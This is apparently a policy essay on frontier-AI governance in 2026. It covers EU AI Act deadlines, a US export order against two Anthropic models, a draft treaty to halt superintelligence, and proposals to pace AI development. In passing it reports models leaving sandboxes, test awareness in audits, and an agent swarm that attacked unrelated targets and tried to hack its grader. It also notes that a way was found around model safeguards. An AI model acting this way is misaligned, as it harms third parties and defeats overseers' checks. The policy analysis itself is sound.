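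Legislators would not need to rewrite such a law whenever training methods changed. It could also cover matters that can't be judged from a model's properties, such as whether a company protects its research secrets or could detect an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It would apply to models that a company keeps for itself, such as Anthropic's Model 2, without anyone first having to work out how much compute went into them.

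A legislature could instead name the dangerous properties, such as a strong tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it is too early to do this. Researchers disagree about how to measure such properties and which ones should cause alarm, and a law that waits for them to agree cannot help settle the question. The properties may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to check. This is a good argument against making basic reporting wait for a safety milestone, but a much weaker one against using milestones later to decide what companies already under supervision must do or may stop doing.

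Company size is also an imperfect proxy, because a small developer can cheaply acquire some of a stronger model's abilities by training its own model on the stronger one's outputs. How size is measured also matters. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product or revenue would escape California's fuller duties even if it trained the world's most powerful model. A threshold based on research spending would cover it.

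### An EU start date that depended on standards

The Commission's 2025 amendments included a rule that would have made the start of some duties depend on progress in regulation itself. The rule covered high-risk AI systems, the AI Act's term for AI used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, education, migration and access to essential services, and for AI that makes products such as machinery safe. A frontier model may power a recruitment tool, but these duties apply to the tool, not the model. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the final amendments did not defer the duties for general-purpose models.

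The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most uses and a year later for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*. Companies expected to rely on harmonised standards, which are technical documents that turn general requirements, such as adequate human oversight, into specific steps. But the standards were late, so companies would have had to guess how to comply. Some of the national authorities and testing bodies that would apply the standards were also late.

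The Commission therefore proposed to start the duties only once it had formally decided that enough support was available, in the form of standards, common specifications or guidelines. Companies would then have had six months to comply, or twelve for AI in regulated products. Without such a decision, the duties would still have begun on 2 December 2027 for most uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

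Usable standards help people judge whether a system is safe, so this condition was a safety milestone with a deadline. The deadline was important because industry experts help write the standards, and without a final date, companies that wanted to delay the law could have worked slowly. The condition also allowed for partial progress, since the Commission could have treated guidelines as sufficient before every standard was finished, but this would have made its decision harder to predict.

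The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, dropped the condition and wrote the two final dates into the law. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists them as the new start dates. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun.

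Both institutions preferred fixed dates because they wanted legal certainty. A company can hire staff and book auditors for December 2027, but it cannot easily plan for a date six months after a decision that officials might take at any time. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists late standards among the causes of a heavier burden on companies than legislators had expected. Late standards were therefore a reason for a longer delay, but the delay ends on a fixed date whether or not the standards are ready.

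Lawmakers gave companies a predictable date, but also the longest delay that the Commission's proposal allowed. Under that proposal, if the Commission had declared the standards ready on 1 December 2026, the duties for recruitment tools would have started on 1 June 2027, six months earlier than they now will. The Commission could have met much of the objection by promising a year's notice, though that would have used up most of the time saved.

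The European Commission published no impact assessment with its proposal. It described the amendments as technical and said there were no policy options it could meaningfully test and compare. That is hard to accept for the start date, because Parliament and the Council had a clear alternative and chose it. An estimate of how soon the standards might be ready would have helped them judge how useful the condition was. If the standards are still late at the end of 2027, companies will have the same complaint as before, and legislators will have to decide whether to postpone the duties again.

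### The order of 12 June 2026

The US federal government had no compute threshold in law when it took the strongest action so far against a frontier model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security, which called for a voluntary framework for giving the government access to top models before release. According to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, the National Security Agency was to develop classified tests of hacking ability and set the level at which a model would qualify for review. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

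Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced models.

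Press accounts cited by Mayer Brown trace the order to a warning from another American company. The company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that gave access to their full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models had them too.

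A way around the safeguards cannot have been the only trigger, because the UK AI Security Institute's experts had found one for every system they tested. Officials may have been more worried about what these two models could do without safeguards, but they did not publish a level of hacking ability above which a developer needs a licence. Some observers suspected a different motive, because the government had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February, when it designated the company a supply chain risk. Without a published threshold, neither Anthropic nor the officials could show whether the company had been treated like other developers.

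The legal basis was also new. The Commerce Department relied partly on its power to control emerging technologies and partly on rules against helping military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology behind it, was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

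The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5, but kept Fable 5 restricted. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. In under three weeks, the government had moved from no release to limited release to full release, roughly as in the earlier example with three bands. Mythos 5 returned first even though it had weaker safeguards, which makes sense if officials cared most about who was using a model, since the defenders of a power grid have good reasons to look for software flaws.

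It is unclear why officials lifted the controls. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had led to the decision. DW reported that Anthropic would also cooperate with the government on a protocol. If the new safeguards were decisive, officials lifted a restriction because of safety progress. But nobody outside the talks knows how good the safeguards had to be, so another developer cannot aim for the same standard.

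### A licensing system without a published standard

The order soon affected other companies. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it publicly as planned. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress cites. OpenAI agreed voluntarily, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that did not satisfy the government.

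In his analysis for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner calls the result a licensing system in practice. The center, a left-leaning think tank and critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to a president deciding in secret which models the public may use. The administration could favour a political ally or a company in which the president had invested, and outsiders might never find out. In June, *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already reached a similar conclusion about licensing. It was published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the technology industry.

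The government reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in the national security law journal Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether participating developers can still share their models with other governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

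Without a published threshold, the Commerce Department could respond to a new danger without waiting for a statute, and developers could not train a model to stay just below the threshold. But a government can publish the level of ability that triggers a review and still keep its tests secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes roughly this, by analogy with export rules for computer hardware, which use public measures such as processor speed. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish technical parameters through an existing category of export controls.

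Under both ideas, a developer would know when a restriction might begin but not how it would end. Just Security had asked the government in June to explain what Anthropic must do to remove the threat. Conner wants Congress to give the president clear power to restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Congress could also require each order to name the test that the safeguards must pass before the model can return. Officials could still act within days, and the developer's safety team would know what it had to achieve.

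## Proposals to halt AI development until safety is shown

The Commerce Department's June order restricted two models without stating what would end the restriction. Campaigners for a much wider ban have named conditions for lifting it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, released a one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay until scientists broadly agree that development "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

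Under this binary threshold, partial progress on safety changes nothing until both conditions hold.

People who agree on little else signed the statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the political strategist Steve Bannon as a signatory alongside Prince Harry and Hinton, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that five Nobel laureates signed. The Future of Life Institute has counted more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

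The statement had to be short for both Bannon and Hinton to sign it, and it leaves out most of what a law would need. It doesn't specify which scientists must agree, or how many. Public support is easier to measure. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports the organisers' polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. But that poll measured support for the ban. Lifting the ban would require public support for building superintelligence, and the statement sets no percentage for that.

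Some politicians now want a ban on artificial superintelligence with no conditions for lifting it. Slashdot's *Bernie Sanders Proposes Artificial Superintelligence Ban Amid Rogue AI Hackings* (2026), quoting The Hill, reports that Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar called for a permanent ban in September. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain. A permanent ban avoids arguments about whether safety has been shown, but it provides no way to change the rule as safety research progresses.

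### What the draft agreement forbids

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, have described in detail how a conditional halt might work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, includes a complete draft treaty of fifteen articles. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can't test for that safely, so the draft limits training compute instead.

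| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs | No approval needed |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOPs | Banned |

The main limit is a tenth of the compute at which the EU's extra duties begin. It is below the 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the limit by mid-2025.

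To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into declared facilities open to inspection. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPs and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so an undeclared group of that size could not do much.

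That calculation assumes that training methods do not improve. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate at which the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after two years those 16 chips could match the original two-year run in about 81 days. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI and into better AI chips, but it permits research on specific applications, such as drug discovery.

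### Who could end the halt, and on what evidence

The United States and China would form the initial Executive Council, which would act only when both agreed. A technical body would propose changes to the thresholds, and either country could veto them. The head of that body could make urgent changes alone, but they would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. Either government could therefore keep the halt in place indefinitely, and the two together could end it at any time.

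None of the fifteen articles states what evidence would justify resuming development. The agreement has unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, which they describe as open to debate:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over years, of solving the problems they work on.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
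- Governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems.
- A single, globally monitored project exists to develop AI cautiously.

The first two conditions resemble the statement's requirement of scientific consensus, but none of the four requires public support. The first is the most useful to officials because they can inspect a track record. However, researchers would build that record on models far weaker than the ones the council would be deciding whether to allow.

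### Why partial safety might not be enough

Developers normally learn from failure. When Anthropic sees a model leave its sandbox, it can change the training and test again, so a failure rate of 3.1% is tolerable as long as someone can still correct the next failure. Scher and colleagues think a misaligned superintelligence could make correction impossible by permanently disempowering humanity. They also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems that capable. Methods that had worked on every earlier model would then first be tested against those problems in a situation where nobody could correct a failure.

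Suppose developers build ten such systems, each with an independent 10% risk of irreversible disaster. The chance of avoiding disaster is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. Halving each system's risk raises that chance to about 60%, and cutting each risk to 1% raises it to about 90%. Partial progress is worth having in this example, but it does not make going ahead acceptable, since even ten systems with a 1% risk each leave roughly a one-in-ten chance of losing everything.

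So the irreversibility argument gives a stronger reason to refuse to permit development in exchange for partial safety progress than to consider that progress worthless. Its strength also depends on the size of the risk. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Most respondents put it lower. Someone who thinks the risk is one in 10,000, or who expects dangerous systems to cause recoverable accidents first, has much less reason to want a halt.

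The argument for a halt also requires that waiting reduce the risk. If each system still carried a 10% risk after a decade of research, the halt would have postponed the danger by a decade, which has some value, but would not have reduced it.

### Small relaxations and simple inspections

A second argument for a single line is that each relaxation makes the next one harder to refuse. If the council doubled the compute limit after a good safety result, developers could point to the absence of disaster at the new level and ask for another doubling. Ten doublings would raise the limit about a thousandfold.

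Schelling's defence of bright lines only partly applies here, because 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs is one point in a range and marks no difference in kind. A rule of "no superintelligence" does mark one, but nobody could be sure a country had crossed that line until it was too late. The draft also leaves room for gradual relaxation, because the technical body may exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe, in some cases even when they exceed the main limit. The requirement for American and Chinese agreement would slow any relaxation and, equally, any necessary tightening.

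The third argument is that rival governments can check a ban on large training runs without agreeing about how safe any model is. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. A graduated rule that allowed stronger models with stronger safeguards would require far more intrusive checks, because American and Chinese inspectors would have to judge whether the safeguards at each other's companies worked.

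An inspector can check any fixed limit, whether or not it amounts to a ban. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which left many tests legal. An AI treaty could likewise raise a compute limit in agreed steps and be just as easy to inspect at each step. The research ban is the hardest part of the draft treaty to verify, because a few people with ordinary computers could break it. Proposed remedies include interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and placing auditors inside some organisations.

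### Experiments on avoiding a shared catastrophe

Even a limit that inspectors can check is of little use if countries would rather exceed it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied when people will pay to avoid a shared danger. They had climate change in mind but didn't tell the participants.

The economists put 400 students at a German university into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid all ten members €0.05, but if the group bought too few, every member lost a much larger sum. The students first announced a non-binding target for the group and a non-binding pledge for themselves, then decided what to buy. In some groups, the required number of chips, the size of the loss or both remained uncertain until a computerised wheel settled them at the end.

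| Required chips | Loss per member | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | Between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Between 100 and 200 | Between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Cooperation survived uncertainty about the size of the loss but collapsed under uncertainty about the threshold. When the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine members have bought their 15 each, a student who leaves out one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 payment, which is less than the €1 the chip costs. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten members combined, so the group would do best to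 buy 200.

The students seemed to understand this. Groups facing an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than the other groups did, then bought about half as many chips. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% of students bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested how much uncertainty about the threshold groups could tolerate. Its model predicted that cooperation would fail once the range of possible thresholds was wider than about 16 chips. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, four of the ten groups contributed enough to be certain of safety, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of it. When it lay between 140 and 160, every group failed.

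The effect was milder when people played repeatedly and could watch one another. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six. The average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90% with a known threshold and 42% with a very uncertain one. Halfway through, some groups received a warning that narrowed the uncertainty. A precise warning raised the chance to 61%, though with ten groups per treatment the increase could have been luck. A vague warning didn't help.

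These results support setting a limit that everyone knows, and they count against relying on fear of a danger whose threshold nobody knows. AI is an extreme case of such a danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. They set their limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs to leave a safety margin below that scale.

The students with a known threshold cooperated because missing it would cost them €15, whereas a country that trained a model with 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs would almost certainly suffer no catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the natural consequences are too uncertain to deter anyone, countries have to impose penalties themselves. They cite the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries outside it. The draft AI agreement would similarly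 deny chips to countries outside it, so its success would depend mostly on enforcement and much less on whether 10<sup>24</sup> is the right number.

The experiments also leave out a major feature of AI competition, the reward for crossing the line first. A government might expect superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage over its rivals, but the students had no such incentive. However, two governments can monitor each other more easily than ten anonymous students can.

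The research also offers some support for intermediate steps. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which groups had to reach a known target halfway through the game and another at the end. The halfway target modestly improved their chance of reaching the final one.

### A condition that nobody can test

A common objection to a conditional halt is that its condition may never be met. Researchers can't observe how a superintelligence behaves before someone builds one, so a sceptic can always say that the evidence comes from weaker systems. Supporters of a halt can reply that if nobody can show that a system is safe, nobody should build it. That position is consistent, but it turns a temporary ban into a permanent one that nobody voted for. Scher and colleagues accept that the halt could last decades and would forgo real benefits from better AI.

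The opposite failure, ending the halt too early, seems at least as likely. Anthropic's staff felt strong pressure to declare their models below a threshold that would have forced a pause, and governments under a halt would have far more at stake. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Because the treaty requires no evidence, two frightened governments could announce that a consensus existed. The mutual veto would stop either government from doing this alone, but it would not stop them from doing it together.

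Negotiators could reduce this danger by choosing the judges and the tests in advance. They might, for example, require a panel appointed for long terms to confirm that safety methods had predicted the behaviour of several new models before anyone ran them. Such a result would not prove that the methods work on superintelligence, but a government that wanted to lift the halt early would have to overrule the panel in public.

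### Safety research without new models

A halt could also deprive safety researchers of the models they need to study. For example, test awareness shaped more of Mythos 5.2's behaviour in audits than that of earlier Claude models, so researchers working only with models from 2024 would have had less of it to examine. The moratorium that biologists called for in 1974 covered only certain genetic experiments, so related work could still produce evidence, but a compute limit would stop every general-purpose model above the limit.

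The draft answers part of this objection. Researchers would keep today's models, which they still understand poorly, and could ask for exemptions to run safety evaluations. But the limit on further training might restrict their work sooner than expected, since some safety methods involve retraining a model. Officials would also have to distinguish safety research from forbidden capability research. Ren and colleagues found that several safety benchmarks closely follow general capability, which suggests that this would often be hard.

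Another version of the objection is that better AI could do the safety research itself, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, that stronger ones would be more dangerous, and that either might be untrustworthy. Automated researchers reduced ten measured failures in August 2026, which weakens the first point, but the models did poorly at choosing between research proposals, which supports it.

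Progress since 2025 has also made the proposed halt harder to carry out. Scher and colleagues focused on training partly because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision. Inspectors would now have to check whether anyone was training new models and what existing models were working on, and Scher and colleagues consider the second check much harder. This difficulty is their main reason for not waiting. The campaigner Andrea Miotti also opposes waiting, and in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urges governments to act before another "warning shot".

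### Countries outside the agreement

If only careful countries halt AI development, the others catch up. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if both countries paused, everyone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

Control of chips is the most convincing answer to this. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features. Countries that joined could buy chips and use them under supervision, while outsiders would be refused by default. A country that left would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. This leverage will weaken as China builds up its own chip industry, which is another reason China would have to be a founding member.

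Beyond trade measures, the draft authorises sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres, including those of countries that never signed. Scher and colleagues argue that stating this openly makes the threat more credible and limits its misuse. Authorising such attacks also means that a mistaken intelligence report could start a war. The Executive Council would review each attack, but the draft does not require a country to get the council's approval first.

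Critics also worry that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues concede this risk, but argue that an uncontrolled race could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Narrow legal powers and public reporting would reduce the risk of abuse, though these safeguards would be hardest to secure in countries that are already authoritarian.

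Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political support for such a treaty did not exist when they wrote it. They therefore sketch a possible route that begins with a joint American and Chinese declaration and research on verification. The two governments would later notify each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate the ban. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations asked for measures closer to those early stages than to a ban. Responding for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation's urgency required practical solutions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since argued for slowing AI development instead of stopping it.

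## Proposals to slow AI development by measured steps

Amodei's alternative to a halt is pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance. Several groups proposed ways to do this in 2026. The limit might be a share of a company's computing power, a waiting time or an estimate of danger. Progress on safety could justify loosening any of these limits, but most of the proposals do not use it that way.

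Nearly all of these proposals target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, and those successors then do it faster. If that loop runs quickly enough, a company could have several new generations of models before its safety staff understand the first.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. So they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development.

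The signatories asked for the means to slow AI development but did not call for a slowdown. They did not specify what capability should trigger one or what evidence should end it. This probably made it easier for more than a thousand people at rival companies to sign, but they may disagree about what comes next. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment urging coordination to slow what he called a "deadly race". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

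IFP, an American think tank, suggested that the government specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to other uses, such as running existing models for customers and building new applications. This is an if-then rule like Karnofsky's, but it triggers a change of activity instead of a pause. Because the thresholds depend on severe risk and not just on speed, a company that found a safe way to automate research could in principle continue.

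Setting the thresholds would be difficult. In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the same group accepts that the evidence shows rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but it is less sure how much automation will accelerate AI capabilities or whether it will pose severe risks. The group still recommends preparing, partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on data centres.

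### The AI Futures Project's four options

A week after the letter, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, proposed more specific mechanisms in *How to pace the US frontier*. They set out four options, which they called tentative. They would start with the simplest and work towards the best, choosing either the compute shares or the lag along the way.

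| Option | What would change the limit | Does safety progress loosen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on improving frontier models | Readiness of a rule that allows training to resume | No |
| At least 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety work | Measurements of AI capabilities | No |
| Only models about nine months old may automate AI research | The passage of time | No |
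| Maximum risk, such as 1% a month | Independent assessors' estimates | Yes |

The pause would be a stopgap that ends when regulators are ready to run something better, so the milestone is their readiness, not the safety of any model. To enforce the pause, the government could make companies use all their computing power to run models for customers, leaving none for training. Lifland and colleagues would skip this option if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away.

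The minimum shares would leave a company at most 5% of its computing power for unpublished research. If it previously used half, the computing power for that research would fall to a tenth of its former level, but would return to that level in a little over two years if the company's total computing power tripled each year. A fixed percentage therefore slows a growing company only temporarily. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure capabilities, partly with private tests that companies cannot prepare for, and adjust the percentages accordingly.

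Under this proposal, auditors would check only that the company had published all the code and results from the 25% share, with limited exceptions. They would not have to judge whether the work was safety research or capability research. A company that used the share to build stronger models would be giving its discoveries to its rivals. But those rivals could use the discoveries too, so a company willing to share its methods could still speed up the whole field.

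Under a nine-month lag, a company could not use a model for internal research until nine months after the model finished training, so each advance would take longer to contribute to the next. Lifland and colleagues also value the lag because it would delay when a model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to serve the model's own aims.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that capabilities would build up during the lag without real-world feedback on whether the models were well aligned. The reader also thought the end of training would be hard to define. The first objection is weaker if customers may use the new model during the lag, since the company would then see how it behaves in ordinary work, though not how it behaves as an AI researcher.

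### A risk limit of 1% a month

Under the last option, independent assessors would estimate each company's contribution to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Lifland and colleagues give "less than 1% existential risk per month" as an example of a limit. They think this option would be ideal if it were run well, because companies would have a reason to choose safer methods. A company might accept an algorithm that needed ten times as much computing power if it lowered the risk, and it could train stronger models whenever it had a strong safety case.

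A limit of 1% a month allows a risk of about 11.4% over a year, since the chance of getting through twelve months is 0.99<sup>12</sup>, or about 88.6%. Over five years the risk is about 45%. If the limit applied to each company separately and three companies each used their full allowance, with independent risks, their combined risk over a year would be about 30%. Holding one company to 1% a year would require a monthly limit of about 0.08%, or one in 1,200.

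If the existential disaster were extinction, a risk of 11.4% a year would be more than 1,000 times the British nuclear regulators' limit of 1 in 10,000, and everyone would be exposed to it. Lifland and colleagues offered the figure as an illustration, so they might not accept it as a legal limit. But a legislature that adopted it would allow more risk than most voters would guess.

The other difficulty is knowing whether a company is within the limit. A nuclear regulator can combine failure rates for pumps and valves that engineers have watched for decades. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and a bad assessor's mistakes would come to light too late. A company whose true risk was 5% a month would still have a 54% chance of completing a year without disaster. Its assessors could report a monthly risk of 1% throughout that year and seem to have been right.

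Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that risk assessment is subjective, which makes this option more vulnerable than the others to an incompetent or malicious government. Koessler and colleagues shared this doubt about risk estimates, but added that risk thresholds could play a more direct role if the estimates became more reliable. Better estimation would then itself be a safety milestone, and a law could require assessors to show that they had accurately forecast smaller, more frequent incidents before it let them make larger decisions.

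### Whether the government could act at once

Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require American companies to pace development today, with little setup time. A reader of their blog replied that no existing statute mentions compute allocation or capability caps, and estimated that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years. Another reader pointed out that Congress has passed emergency bills within days.

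Both sides can cite the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic. Officials took two models off the market quickly, but on a legal basis that a customer challenged in court. A pacing rule would have to last much longer than that order, which would give companies more time and more reason to sue.

An American slowdown would not necessarily give China the lead, either. Lifland and colleagues argue that Chinese companies would also slow down, because they would have weaker American models to train on and worse American algorithms to steal. That would reduce the disadvantage to the United States of slowing down alone, but it would not slow the progress Chinese companies make independently.

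### Amodei's June proposal and the "regulatory ladder"

Amodei's position changed quickly during 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. Better safeguards would help a model pass, so safety progress would count directly, but the proposal set no numerical threshold for "unacceptable".

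Anthropic's Roadmap had promised a "regulatory ladder", a set of rules that become stricter as the risk rises. The company counted its policy goal as completed with a framework dated June 2026. In Amodei's summary, however, the June proposal had only one well-defined step, the testing regime. He raised the possibility of "more aggressive regulatory measures" if models came to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, but his section on regulation named no test result that would mark the change.

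In June, Amodei warned against getting ahead of the evidence. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had decided that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

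Both are serious reasons to change a policy, but nobody had said in June that either would be enough. A ladder that named its triggers would have let readers check whether these events met them. Without one, they had to decide how far to trust Amodei's judgement.

Many distrusted the proposal. Scientific American quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think an earlier Anthropic suggestion of a global mechanism to slow or pause AI was "a genuine call to slow down". Anthropic has since delayed some of its own work, which makes his doubt harder to defend, though it also had commercial reasons to look responsible before its stock-market launch.

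### What Amodei would do with the time

In September Amodei argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers had little to study. Current models offer a great deal of evidence about how alignment succeeds and fails. He thought that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

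This makes the case for pacing depend on safety research, yet his plan includes no measure of its progress. Companies would take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Adequate time might be much longer than two years if the research went badly, and he did not specify which result would let companies speed up again if it went well.

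His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take out of order. In the first, each company would give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, so they could check its training processes as well as its finished models. In the second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made coordination difficult. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

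Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the law to demand of others. He is especially doubtful about the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it. Karpf predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that evaluators on equal pay would depend on the industry's money. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to check Enron.

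METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the August risk report shows that an outside evaluator can contradict the company it evaluates but not overrule it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog made the related point that a company can cooperate while the findings have little effect on it, then restrict access once an audit would constrain its training. A law could fix the access problem more easily than the difference in pay.

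### A waiting period before AI improves AI

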